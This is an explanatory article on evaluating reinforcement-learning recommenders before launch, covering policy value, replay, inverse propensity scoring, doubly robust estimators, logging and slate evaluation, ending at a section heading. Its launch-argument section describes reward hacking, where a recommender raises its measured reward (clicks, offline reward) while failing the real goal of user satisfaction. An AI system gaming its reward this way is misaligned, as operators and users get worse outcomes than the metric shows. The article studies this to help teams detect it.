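# Evaluating Reinforcement-Learning Recommenders Before Launch: Off-Policy Estimates, Holdbacks, Reward Hacking and Drift

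## What has to be shown before a reward-driven recommender is launched

A recommender system is the software that chooses which videos, songs, products or posts each user of an online service sees. Most recommenders learn from records of past behaviour to predict what a user will click or play next. A reinforcement-learning recommender instead learns to choose items that increase its total reward over time. The reward is a number it receives after each choice, based on what the user does with the items or on a model's estimate of what the user would do. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes such a system at YouTube, where it chose among millions of videos.

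After training a new version of a recommender, a team can usually show only that a metric improved on old data or in a test. Deciding whether that justifies launching the new version to all users takes several more steps, which are easy to skip.

### Policy, reward, goal, session and value

A policy is the rule that sets the probability of showing each item to a given user at a given moment. Training changes the policy, and a launch replaces one policy with another.

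The reward is the number that the policy is trained to maximise. For a music service, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, set it at 1 for a like plus a tenth of the share of the track that the user heard. A track that a user likes and plays to the end scores 1.1, while one abandoned halfway without a like scores 0.05. One like therefore counts for as much as ten complete plays, although users liked only 1.13% of the tracks in the data. The designers chose this ratio rather than deriving it from the data.

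The reward is a stand-in for the goal, which is what the operator wants, such as lasting user satisfaction. Operators can rarely measure the goal directly, and the easy measurements are imperfect. *MTRec* (2025), a paper on short-video recommendation, gives the standard example: a click on a video does not necessarily mean the user was satisfied after watching it.

*WatchLens* (2026), a platform for video experiments, defines a session as one continuous span between a user entering the service and leaving it. Matveev and colleagues define it more narrowly, as an unbroken run of tracks that the recommender chose, and treat a song that the user searched for as background information about the user.

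Policy value is the average reward a policy would earn across the users who might arrive, the policy's random choices and the chance variation in users' responses. It is an average per showing for single recommendations and an average total for sessions, often with later rewards counted for less. Matveev and colleagues multiply rewards by a further 0.9 at each step, so a session with a liked and completed track, then a half-played track, then a completed track is worth 1.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.81 × 0.1 = 1.226. The mean over the real sessions in their test data was 0.5855. A policy's value can't be observed directly, so it has to be estimated from samples.

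### Two kinds of system

The YouTube system learns from logged behaviour to maximise reward over a session. It has no realistic simulator to train in because, as Chen and colleagues point out, observing a reward requires a real recommendation to a real user. The logs came from earlier and parallel recommenders that chose items differently, so training corrects for the mismatch with importance weights, which compare how likely the new and old policies were to show each item. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), YouTube's main correction produced a small gain in a live test, raising watch time by 0.85% while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16%. Whether that is an improvement depends on what YouTube intends watch time to measure.

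To build a generative recommender, engineers write each item as a short code and train a model to produce the code of the next item, much as a language model produces the next word. At this stage the model imitates the logs. The video company Kuaishou says in its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) that a model that only fits what an older system displayed cannot outperform that system. Kuaishou therefore trained a separate network, a reward model, to combine predicted clicks, likes, long views and other responses into one preference score. For a random 1% of the users in its training stream, the recommender generates 512 candidate videos and the reward model scores each of them. Training then makes the candidates that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. *ReAlign* (2026) applies the same method to ordering lists and needs the reward model only during training.

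By late 2026 this two-stage training had become standard for generative recommenders, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which lists production systems at Taobao, Tmall, JD, Pinterest and Kuaishou. But many systems in the family use no reward model and instead reward the policy for generating the item the user chose next in the log.

In a YouTube-style system, every reward in the log records something a user did, but it may not be informative about a policy that would have shown other things. A reward model can score any item, including those no user has seen, but its scores are predictions. A higher average may mean that recommendations are better, or that the recommender has learned to choose items the model overrates. Matveev and colleagues argue that OneRec-style training brings the recommender into agreement with its reward model and does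 not optimise long-term reward. The two approaches can overlap in practice, since their own system learns from logs but also uses a model of user feedback to help estimate its value.

### A running example

Suppose a service has two items and shows one at a time. Users click item A on 10% of showings and item B on 15%. The reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

| | Click rate | Old policy shows it | New policy shows it |
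|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Item B | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Policy value | | 0.110 | 0.135 |

The old policy's value is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.110, and the new policy's is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.135. If the service recorded its data while running the old policy, the old policy is the logging policy and the new one is the target policy. Off-policy evaluation means estimating the target policy's value from the logging policy's data.

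The example assumes a generous gain of 23% (0.025 on 0.110), whereas Kuaishou treats a 0.1% change in the time users spend in its app as statistically significant.

### Why a before-and-after average is not enough

Suppose the team switches policies on a Monday and the click rate on its dashboard rises from 0.110 to 0.135. Even though that is exactly the true difference between the policies, the dashboard is weak evidence for it.

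Each average depends on chance in three ways: which users arrive, which item the policy picks for them, and how they respond. Suppose half the visitors are casual users, who click A 5% of the time and B 10%, and half are keen users, who click A 15% of the time and B 20%. The overall rates are still 10% and 15%. Over 1,000 showings to fresh visitors, the old policy earns 110 clicks on average. The standard deviation (a typical swing) in that count is 1.6 clicks from who arrives, 0.6 from the policy's picks, and 9.7 from the users' responses. The combined standard deviation is 9.9 clicks, because the squares of independent standard deviations add. The picks matter little here only because A and B have such similar click rates. With 1,000 showings before the switch and 1,000 after, a rise of 25 clicks or more would occur about 4% of the time even if the team had changed nothing.

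More traffic reduces this noise to a typical swing of 0.0003 in the click rate at a million showings, but it does not correct for a lasting change in who arrives. If a school holiday raises the share of keen users from a half to three quarters, the click rates become 12.5% for A and 17.5% for B, and the old policy's click rate becomes 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.175 = 0.135. The dashboard would then show the whole promised gain even though the policy had not changed.

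The *OneRec Technical Report* warns that the same metric can take different absolute values in different periods, and compares versions only within the same period. For example, it reports predicted viewing rate in two comparisons that appear to involve the same pair of models, since their online results are identical. Reinforcement learning raised the rate from 0.2239 to 0.2387 in one comparison, a gain of 6.6%, and from 0.2198 to 0.2303 in the other, a gain of 4.8%. Combining the "before" value from one comparison with the "after" value from the other would give a gain of either 2.9% or 8.6%.

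Guo, Tong and colleagues at Netflix (2026) make a related complaint in *Beyond Raw Engagement* that raw views and clicks mix the quality of the content with the model's behaviour, the position on the screen and the size of the audience. A good title can look weak merely because a newer model places it badly. They treat measurement as a counterfactual question about what would have happened otherwise. A before-and-after chart can't show what would have happened under the old policy. Running both policies at the same time on randomly chosen users provides that comparison, because an event such as a school holiday then affects both groups alike.

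Even months of steady improvement in offline results can be noise. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *AutoLR*, studied an automated system for improving the recommender of Dashen, a gaming-community app owned by NetEase. A proposed change could become the baseline for the next round if it beat the current version by a fixed margin in a single offline run. The reference margin in their analysis was 0.001, and the middle half of all the results spanned about 0.0012. Some changes pass such a rule by luck, and because only apparent gains are recorded, the record can only rise. They call this the "KEEP ratchet", and they could not determine from their archive how much of the apparent progress was real.

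### From offline estimate to rollout

Before launch, teams usually start with tests that need few resources and move on to those that need more. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes using offline estimates to select a few candidates for a live experiment, since detecting a small effect can take weeks and millions of users. At Dashen, engineers choose which offline winners enter an A/B test, a randomised comparison on limited traffic, and human reviewers then decide on full rollout; Zhang and colleagues count 1,586 completed offline evaluations and nine documented launch reviews. Kuaishou gave OneRec 5% of traffic for a week, then expanded it to about 25% of requests. Monitoring continues after rollout. The job-search system in *SAGE* (2026) sends daily relevance measurements to dashboards after a version has reached most members, and *Decomposing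 Staleness in Recommender Systems* (2026) reports a two-month holdback, in which a group of users went without the new feature so that its effect could still be measured.

### The launch argument

The step from "the measured reward is higher" to "launch it" rests on six premises.

1. The estimate measures what the new policy would earn. If the old policy had never shown item B, no arithmetic on its logs could recover B's 15% click rate.

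2. The gain is not luck. With 1,000 showings a side, chance alone can produce the whole difference between 0.110 and 0.135.

3. The reward still tracks the goal once the system optimises it. Suppose 80% of the people who click A are glad they did, against 40% for B. Satisfied clicks then fall from 0.076 per showing under the old policy to 0.066 under the new one, while clicks rise. The general problem is reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward in ways that fail the goal; Kuaishou blamed a slight case of it when one training choice raised the offline reward by 5.61% but time in the app by only 0.04%.

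4. The test result carries over to full deployment. A policy on a small slice of traffic learns mostly from data that another policy generated, and a full launch changes that. At Facebook, engineers used a platform called Horizon to train a policy that decides which notifications to send. Its live comparison with the older system started level and improved as the policy came to learn from its own data, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. An early reading would have understated the gain. In other systems the error could run the other way.

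5. The short-run gain lasts. Users may click B out of curiosity for a week and be tired of it within a month.

6. The world stays enough like the data. Items age, audiences change and tastes move, which is to say that there is drift, and B's 15% may belong to last month.

The argument depends on all six premises. If a team were 90% sure of each, and the premises were independent, it would be only 53% sure that all six were true. They are not really independent, but the calculation illustrates the risk of checking one very carefully and accepting the others without scrutiny.

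A small randomised experiment helps most with the first two, because it tests the new policy on real users and lets evaluators calculate directly how much of the result could be due to chance. If it records only clicks, it adds no evidence about how clicks relate to satisfaction, and a week of data cannot show what will happen in the third month.

Because a launch can be reversed, a team can reasonably release a new version without being sure of it and roll back if it disappoints, as long as failures show up quickly in the reward. But in the satisfied-clicks case, the click rate settles at 0.135 and stays there, so a team that watches only clicks has no reason to roll back.

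## Estimating a new policy's value from old logs

The first premise of the launch argument is that the estimate measures what the new policy would earn, although every record available before launch comes from the old policy. The running example is the simplest case, a single recommendation. Every difficulty below is worse for lists of items and whole sessions.

### Agreement with the log

Most academic papers on recommendation test a new model by hiding some items that users clicked or bought and measuring how highly the model ranks them. *Joint Policy-Value Learning for Recommendation* (Jeunen, Rohde and colleagues, 2020) points out that these scores tend to diverge from live results.

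The running example shows one reason. Suppose the service logs 1,000 showings under the old policy: 800 of A, with 80 clicks, and 200 of B, with 30 clicks. We can score each policy by how often it would pick the item the user clicked. The old policy would pick it in 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70 of the 110 cases, or 64%. The new policy would pick it in 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 30 = 45 cases, or 41%. The new policy looks far less accurate, even though it would earn 23% more clicks, because the old policy showed A so often that most of the logged clicks are on A.

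Replay is a better method. The evaluator goes through the log, checks what the new policy would show at each point, keeps only the cases where that matches what was actually shown, and averages their rewards. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) proves that this estimate is right on average if the logging policy chose uniformly at random. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, compared replay with live tests on Yahoo's front page and found it accurate.

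The old policy in the running example does not choose uniformly. Out of 1,000 showings, the two policies agree on A about 240 times and on B about 140 times. Those 380 showings produce 24 + 21 = 45 clicks, so replay estimates the new policy's click rate at 0.118, while the true rate is 0.135.

In practice the error can be much larger. In *Comparing Offline and Online Evaluation Results of Recommender Systems*, Rehorek, Biza and colleagues (2018) ran three models live on a small share of the "watch next" recommendations at Showmax, a video-streaming service. They also replayed the models against the production system's logs.

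| Model recommends by | Live click rate | Replay estimate | Agreements with the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar users | 6.21% | 1.26% | 109,027 |
| Similar item descriptions | 5.46% | 5.16% | 12,937 |
| Similar rating patterns | 3.84% | 3.69% | 9,536 |

Replay ranked the best model last. Rehorek and colleagues explain that a model unlike the production system gets credit only where the two agree, and those shared recommendations tend to be safe choices that users click often. This explains the other two models' good scores, but it doesn't fully explain the first model's 1.26%, since the production system, which that model closely resembles, earned 6.06% live.

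### Inverse propensity scoring

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) reweights logged rewards to correct for differences between the old and new policies. The evaluator multiplies each reward by its importance weight, which is the new policy's probability of showing the item divided by the old policy's, and then averages over the whole log.

To see why this works, take one kind of user and write p(a) for the old policy's probability of showing item a, q(a) for the new policy's, and r(a) for the item's average reward. Item a turns up in the log with probability p(a), and when it does it contributes q(a)/p(a) × r(a) on average. So the expected contribution of one logged showing is

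Σ p(a) × [q(a)/p(a)] × r(a) = Σ q(a) × r(a),

where the sum runs over all items. The old policy's probabilities cancel, and what remains is the new policy's value for that kind of user. The same cancellation happens for every other kind, so it holds for the average too. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased: it can miss on any one log, but over many logs the misses average out to zero. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, give the full proof and trace the estimator back to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson.

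In the running example, A's weight is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and B's is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The estimate is (80 × 0.375 + 30 × 3.5)/1,000 = 0.135, which equals the new policy's true value.

The cancellation works only if the recorded p(a) is the probability the old policy actually used. That probability must also be above zero for every item the new policy might show, which is called the coverage condition. Finally, r(a) must be the same under both policies, which fails if the old policy chose items using information about the user that is missing from the log. Agarwal and Kakade add that the estimate applies to the period the log covers, and predicts future value only if users and items stay the same.

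### The cost of large weights

The 200 showings of B carry 70% of the total weight, so the estimate depends mostly on the 30 clicks B received. One extra click on B would raise the estimate by 0.0035, compared with 0.0004 for one extra click on A.

Effective sample size roughly measures how much data remains after weighting. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is 1,000²/2,562.5, or about 390, so the 1,000 logged showings are worth roughly 390 showings of the new policy itself. The measure ignores the rewards and is somewhat too high in this case, since a live sample of about 324 showings would match the estimate's standard deviation of 0.019.

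The estimate's variance grows with the square of the weights, so it rises quickly as the two policies differ more. If the old policy had shown B 2% of the time instead of 20%, B's weight would be 35 and the effective sample size would fall to about 41.

The most common response is clipping, which replaces any weight above a chosen limit with that limit. With a limit of 2, the estimate becomes (80 × 0.375 + 30 × 2)/1,000 = 0.090. That is below the old policy's 0.110, so a team relying on this estimate would reject a policy that is 23% better.

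This example is typical. Clipping removes reward from items that the new policy shows much more often than the old one, and a new policy usually shows an item more often because its designers or its training data suggest that the item is better. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2018) makes this point about work at Criteo, an online advertising company. Clipping does little harm only if the new policy performs badly on the items it favours.

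They also looked for a limit on the weights from one of Criteo's live tests that would let them detect a 1% change. The limit had to be below 100 to keep the noise acceptable, but above 10²³ to guarantee an acceptably small bias. Part of the reason is that Criteo's policies choose from an enormous number of possible ranked lists of products.

One correction is to divide by the sum of the clipped weights instead of the number of showings. In the running example this gives 90/700 = 0.129, so the new policy again looks better than the old one. The correction replaces the missing reward on the assumption that the clipped part of the traffic would earn as much as the rest. Gilotte and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. Under the old policy, a tenth of customers are registered and worth 10 each, and the rest are worth 1, for an average of 1.9. A new policy raises the value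 of registered customers to 12 and doesn't change the others, so the true average rises to 2.1. If clipping removes 30% of the weight among registered customers and none elsewhere, the corrected estimate is 1.8, which is below the old policy's 1.9, so the improvement looks like a loss. Correcting separately for each group, or for each individual context, avoids this error.

Gilotte and colleagues then compared four such estimators with the results of 39 live A/B tests, covering a few hundred billion recommendations.

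| Estimator (weights clipped at 100) | Correlation with live gain | Precision | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped | −0.15 | 0.28 | 64% |
| Clipped, one overall correction | 0.24 | 0.47 | 33% |
| Clipped, corrected by group | 0.36 | 0.53 | 28% |
| Clipped, corrected by context | 0.49 | 0.56 | 16% |

Precision is the share of predicted improvements that the live test confirmed. The correlations are uncertain (the first has a margin of ±0.35), but the ordering fits the theory. The comparison excludes unclipped IPS because its results were too noisy to ever rank one policy above the other.

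Even the best of these estimators was wrong about nearly half of the improvements it predicted. That error rate is tolerable for choosing which candidates to test live, because a false alarm wastes one experiment, while a missed improvement may never be considered again. It is much too high to justify a launch without an experiment.

### Dividing by the weights or subtracting a baseline

Some of the noise in IPS comes from chance variation in how often the old policy showed each item. If it had happened to show B 220 times instead of 200, with the click rates unchanged, plain IPS would give 0.145, because the log would contain extra showings of B, which are heavily weighted.

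This kind of luck shows up in the average weight, which is 1.0625 in this log. Its expected value is 1, since Σ p(a) × q(a)/p(a) = Σ q(a) = 1. Self-normalised IPS divides the plain estimate by the average weight, which gives 0.136. This estimate is slightly biased, but the bias disappears as the log grows.

An alternative is to subtract a constant, the baseline, from every reward before weighting and add it back afterwards. In *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024) derived the baseline that minimizes the estimate's variance, which is the covariance between the weights and the weighted rewards divided by the variance of the weights. In the running example, this baseline is 0.156. For the lucky log, the corrected estimate is 0.156 + 0.14475 − 0.156 × 1.0625 = 0.135, which removes all the error.

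Jeunen and Gupta proved in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) that in large samples self-normalisation behaves like a baseline fixed at the new policy's own value. That value is generally not the best baseline, so the best one does at least as well as self-normalisation. The advantage can be tiny. Here the two baselines are 0.135 and 0.156, and the better one lowers the variance by only 0.2%. Jeunen and Gupta expect a larger gap where the policies differ more, and they still regard self-normalisation as a sensible default for very small logs. Estimating the baseline from the same log introduces a small bias, which a team can remove by estimating the baseline on one part of the log and applying it to another.

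Neither method can produce a reliable estimate from a log whose weights are too extreme. In simulations from *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2023), self-normalisation reduced the error in some settings with very large weights, changed it little in others and slightly increased it in a few.

### Items the old policy never showed

If the old policy had shown only A, the log would hold 1,000 showings of A with 100 clicks, and each showing would have a weight of 0.3/1 = 0.3. Plain IPS would give 100 × 0.3/1,000 = 0.030 and the self-normalised version would give 0.030/0.3 = 0.100, while the true value would still be 0.135.

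The plain estimate falls short by 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105, which is what the new policy would earn from B. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) states that, in general, the bias equals the expected reward on the items that the old policy could not show. The self-normalised figure is more likely to mislead because it looks plausible, but it is the value of a policy that shows only A.

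The average weight shows the failure. With full coverage and 1,000 showings, it would typically be within about 0.04 of 1. Here it is 0.3, which means that only 30% of what the new policy would do has any counterpart in the log. An evaluator who looks only at the self-normalised estimate will miss this, because that estimate has already been divided by the average weight.

A log can also lack data on B even when the old policy satisfies coverage. If the old policy shows B once in 10,000 times, IPS is still unbiased, but about nine in ten logs of this size will never show B and will give the same 0.030. In the rare case that a user clicks B, that one click gets a weight of 7,000.

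*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) argues that it is unreasonable to assume full coverage for large catalogues of films or music, where the old policy may give only a small percentage of items any chance of being shown. One of its remedies is to restrict the new policy to items that the old one sometimes showed. The estimate is then sound, but the team loses whatever the excluded items would have added. The alternative is to keep those items and predict their rewards.

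### Predicting the missing rewards

The direct method fits a reward model to the log and averages its predictions over what the new policy would show. Suppose the model correctly predicts 0.10 for A but predicts 0.12 for B, whose real click rate is 0.15. The direct method gives 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.114, an estimate that leaves out most of the new policy's advantage.

This estimate doesn't divide by small probabilities, so it varies little from one log to the next. But it is biased, and a longer log may not help. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) explains that engineers usually fit the reward model without regard to the policy they will evaluate. The model may therefore be accurate on items the new policy rarely shows and poor on those it favours. Overestimates are a particular risk for a policy that picks whatever has the highest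 predicted reward. As Jeunen and colleagues note, a single over-optimistic prediction can badly disrupt such a policy, and an evaluation model that shares the training reward's errors will not reveal the error.

*Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* replaces the fitted model with a language model. The language model predicts which of two recommended lists a user would prefer, given the user's past items and feedback. This method needs less data from the service itself, but it assumes users will keep preferring items similar to those they liked before.

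The doubly robust estimator corrects the direct method's estimate using the log. For each logged showing, the evaluator subtracts the predicted reward from the actual one and multiplies the difference by the importance weight. The average of these products is then added to the direct estimate. In the running example, the model predicted 80 clicks on A and 80 occurred, so A needs no correction. It predicted 24 clicks on B and 30 occurred, so the correction is 6 × 3.5/1,000 = 0.021. Adding this to the direct estimate of 0.114 brings it back to 0.135.

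"Doubly robust" means that the estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the reward model is right. With correct propensities, the logged rewards can be used to correct a bad model's errors. If the model is correct instead, the differences between logged and predicted rewards average zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. Coverage still matters because a log with no showings of B can't be used to correct the prediction for B.

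Researchers disagree about how much the correction improves on IPS in practice. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) concluded that the method "virtually always improves" on IPS. Gilotte and colleagues found that it helps little when clicks are rare, and Gupta and colleagues warn that it is not guaranteed to reduce variance.

Differences in how predictable the rewards are explain much of the disagreement. Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine public classification datasets, counting a choice as correct if it matched the known label. Each example has one fixed label, so a good enough model could in principle predict the reward perfectly. By contrast, at Criteo's click rates of around one in a thousand, even a perfect model can only predict about 0.001 for an outcome that turns out to be 0 or 1.

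The running example is closer to Criteo's case. About 89% of the variance in the IPS estimate comes from randomness in users' responses, which the weights magnify, and no reward model can remove it. Even a perfect model would reduce the standard deviation only from 0.0190 to 0.0180. In this two-item case, the best constant baseline achieves the same reduction without a reward model.

### When the propensities and the model are both wrong

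Dudík and colleagues give an exact formula for the bias. The model's error on each item is multiplied by one minus the ratio of the true propensity to the recorded one, and the bias is the average of these products over the items that the new policy would show.

Suppose faulty software records B's propensity as 0.1 when it was really 0.2, and the model still predicts 0.12 for B. The bias is 0.7 × (1 − 2) × (−0.03) = 0.021, so the doubly robust estimate is 0.156, as far above the true value as the direct method's 0.114 is below it. Plain IPS gives 0.237, which is much further off. If the software had recorded 0.05, the doubly robust estimate would be 0.198, three times as far off as the direct method.

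As a rough guide for a single item, the formula suggests that the doubly robust estimator has less bias than IPS if the model's error is smaller than the item's true reward. It has less bias than the direct method if the true propensity is less than twice the recorded one. This agrees with *Model misspecification and bias for inverse probability weighting and doubly robust estimators* (Waernbaum and Pazzagli, 2017), which found that doubly robust estimation with two wrong models tends to beat weighting alone when the outcome model is only moderately wrong.

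A doubly robust estimate can be poor even when both of its models look good. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, simulated a survey with half the answers missing, which is mathematically the same problem as a log without rewards for the items nobody saw. Both of their models were slightly wrong, but each model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the correct ones, and standard checks showed little sign of a problem. None of the doubly robust methods they tried did better than simply predicting the missing answers. Much of the error came from small propensities, because a slight error in a propensity close to zero causes a large error in the weight.

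Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2025) repeated this simulation in *Rescuing double robustness* and found the standard doubly robust estimate considerably worse than either the direct estimate or the weighted one. They propose limiting the correction so that the final estimate always lies between those two. The limit prevents the worst failures, but it can't recover the true value if both estimates err on the same side. It also wouldn't change the result in the faulty-software example, because 0.156 already lies between 0.114 and 0.237.

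A recommender team's own software chooses what to recommend, so the team can record the actual probability of each choice. This is an advantage over survey statisticians, who have to guess why people did not answer.

### Logging and deliberate randomisation

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, report that technology firms do not routinely log propensities, because computing them for a large catalogue takes too much computation. Software can draw an item at random without working out that item's exact probability. They propose a record that takes less computation, consisting of one item the system could have shown but did not, and its probability relative to that of the item shown. This is enough to estimate how a feature of the content, such as a smiling profile photo, affects users, but IPS needs the propensity itself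 to estimate the value of a whole new policy.

A team without propensities can estimate them by counting how often the old policy showed each item to each kind of user. These estimates can mislead if the policy used information missing from the log. In the earlier example, keen users' click rates were 10 percentage points higher than casual users' on both items. Suppose the old policy showed B to 10% of casual users and 30% of keen ones, and the log does not record which group each user belonged to. Out of 1,000 showings, 800 are still of A and 200 of B, but B's clicks rise to 35 and A's fall to 75. The propensities estimated by counting are 0.8 and 0.2, and IPS gives (75 × 0.375 + 35 × 3.5)/1,000 = 0.151 instead of 0.135. B looks better than it is because the old policy showed it mostly to people who click more on everything.

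The average weight in this log is exactly 1. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows that propensities estimated by counting always give this average, so they pass the check whatever the log leaves out. Self-normalised estimates have the same bias. If the service had recorded the probability it used for each user, IPS would have returned 0.135, even if nobody knew which users were keen.

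If the logging policy is deterministic, always showing its top-scoring item, its propensities are all 1 or 0, so coverage fails wherever the new policy would choose differently. The remedy is to add some randomness before collecting the data. Suppose the service that shows only A starts showing B on a random 5% of occasions. Even if nobody ever clicked B, the service would lose at most 5% of its clicks. Every 1,000 showings would then provide an effective sample of about 101 for the new policy, whereas without the randomness no amount of data would be enough.

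*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) describes a test of this approach on a search engine's advertising system. Engineers randomised the minimum scores that advertisements needed to appear in the main part of the page, and used the logs to estimate what would happen at other settings. They then lowered the minimum scores by about 18% on a separate slice of live traffic, and the estimates closely matched the measured results. A drawback was that randomisation caused a small but statistically significant increase in the number of advertisements per page. The test varied a single setting over a modest range, which is far easier than comparing two policies that choose from a large catalogue.

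Evaluators can also tailor the randomisation to a particular comparison. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) gives a method for choosing the data-collecting policy that minimises the variance of the result. In the running example, given accurate reward predictions, showing B about 54% of the time gives the least noisy comparison of the two policies. This would cut the variance of the estimated difference by about 42% compared with logging under the old policy.

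For each recommendation, the log must include the user information available to the policy, the eligible items, the item chosen, the probability of that choice, and the reward. Gilotte and colleagues had all five at Criteo. The probability must be for what was finally shown on the screen. At Showmax, business rules could filter or promote items after a model had scored them, so Rehorek and colleagues had to reproduce those rules exactly to make offline and live results comparable.

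### Choosing and combining estimators

An evaluation should start with the average weight and the effective sample size, because no estimator makes up for missing coverage. If the average weight is close to 1, the effective sample size is large, and the propensities are the ones the old policy actually used, IPS with a good baseline is a strong starting point and needs no reward model. The doubly robust estimator is worth the extra work when a model can predict much of the variation in rewards. Clipping the weights without a correction is hard to defend when the new policy is supposed to be better than the old one.

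Many services have logs from several old policies, which can improve coverage because one policy may have shown items that another never did. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) compares two ways of using these logs. An evaluator can pool them and divide by the policies' average propensity, or can make a separate estimate from each log and give more weight to the less noisy estimates. Pooling worked better when the old policies were similar and worse when they were very different.

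An evaluator can also combine several estimators applied to the same log. *Meta Off-Policy Estimation* (Jeunen, 2025) does this with a technique that medical researchers use to merge the results of different trials. The method measures how noisy each estimate is and how correlated their errors are, then finds the weighted average with the lowest variance. The weights add up to 1, but some can be negative, so the combined estimate can fall outside the range of the individual estimates.

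Jeunen tested a combination of the self-normalised, baseline-corrected and doubly robust estimates on public data from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion retailer. The retailer had logged one policy that chose at random and another that learned from clicks, and he used the random policy's log to estimate the learning policy's value. In the men's clothing campaign, the combined estimate's confidence interval was 47% as wide as that of the best single estimator. Narrowing the interval that much without combining estimators would take more than four times as much data. The gains were smaller in the retailer's other campaigns. In a simple simulation, combining unbiased estimators gave no practical improvement over the best baseline.

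The technique assumes that every estimator it combines is unbiased. When Jeunen added the direct method, the combination often did better on small simulated logs, but at around a million impressions the direct method's slight bias mattered more than its low variance. The combination gave it heavy weight because of that low variance, and so produced overconfident estimates. Wrong propensities would similarly bias the other estimators. In the log with hidden keen users, plain, self-normalised and baseline-corrected IPS all give 0.151, but their agreement is not evidence that the figure is right.

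## Lists, pipelines and sessions

The estimators so far treat a recommendation as a single item. A real service usually fills a whole page, picks the items from a shortlist that another model has prepared, and makes new recommendations throughout a session. In each of these settings, the new policy can do far more than a log can cover, so evaluators must make assumptions about users or items to get a usable estimate.

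### From one item to a page

A service that ranks 10 items out of 100 can produce about 6 × 10¹⁹ different lists. IPS for whole lists divides the probability that the new policy would produce the exact list in the log by the probability that the old policy would. Most lists that the new policy would produce never appear in the log.

Suppose the page in the running example has ten slots, and each policy fills every slot independently, with repeats allowed. A page with B in all ten slots gets a weight of 3.5¹⁰, or about 276,000. The average squared weight is 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 3.5² = 2.5625 for one slot and 2.5625¹⁰, or about 12,200, for ten. Dividing the number of logged pages by 12,200 gives the effective sample size, which is about 82 for a million pages.

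Evaluators shrink these weights by assuming that a user's response to one slot depends on only part of the page. The strongest assumption is that a response depends only on the item and its position. Evaluators then multiply a click by its own slot's weight alone, which is at most 3.5 here. The weaker cascade assumption is that people read from the top, so a response can depend on the items above it but not on those below. Evaluators then multiply a click by the product of the weights from the top slot down to its own.

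Sometimes a service records only one number for the whole page, such as how long a searcher took to find a useful result. Swaminathan, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Off-policy evaluation for slate recommendation*, showed that evaluators can still avoid whole-list weights if that number is a sum of contributions from the slots, even though nobody observes the contributions. When the old policy fills its slots independently, the weight for a page with n slots is

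w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ − (n − 1).

The contribution of slot 1 illustrates why. Multiplying it by w₁ turns its average into its average under the new policy. Multiplying it by any other slot's weight leaves its average unchanged, because that weight averages 1 and is independent of slot 1. The last term subtracts these n − 1 unchanged copies. The general method, the pseudoinverse estimator, uses regression to handle rankings in which one slot's item affects what can go in the others.

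| Assumption | Largest weight, ten slots | Effective share of the log |
|---|---|---|
| None | 276,000 | 1 in 12,200 |
| Cascade | 3.5 in slot 1, 276,000 in slot 10 | 1 in 2.6 in slot 1, 1 in 12,200 in slot 10 |
| Page reward is a sum over slots; only the total is known | 26 | 1 in 17 |
| Each response depends only on its item and slot | 3.5 | 1 in 2.6 |

The savings are real only if users behave as assumed. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Slate Recommendations with Sequential Reward Interactions* (McInerney, Brost and colleagues, 2020) reports that listeners on a large music service skipped 41% of tracks overall. They skipped 78% of tracks that followed a skip and 21% of tracks that followed one they had played. Part of that gap may come from some listeners skipping more than others, rather than from one track affecting the next.

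The researchers could also check their estimates against a live test, which is rare. For six weeks, the service randomly assigned about four million users to one of four rules for shuffling playlists. The researchers used logs from the purely random rule to predict how many of the first ten tracks listeners would leave unskipped under each rule. The typical error was 1.89 tracks with whole-list weights, 0.26 when they assumed independent slots, and 0.19 with their own estimator. Their estimator lets each response depend on earlier ones, but limits how many weights it multiplies when the effective sample gets too small. More data barely improved the independent-slots estimate, which suggests its error came from the independence assumption and not from noise.

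Even an error of 0.19 unskipped tracks is large for choosing between these rules, because their live averages differed by at most 0.23 (5.86 to 6.09). For listening time, the best estimator's typical error was 43 seconds per session, more than the 36-second gap between the best and worst rules. Estimates with errors this large can still rank policies correctly if they all miss in the same direction, but the typical error isn't enough to tell whether they did.

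### When the list's probability is unknown or always 1

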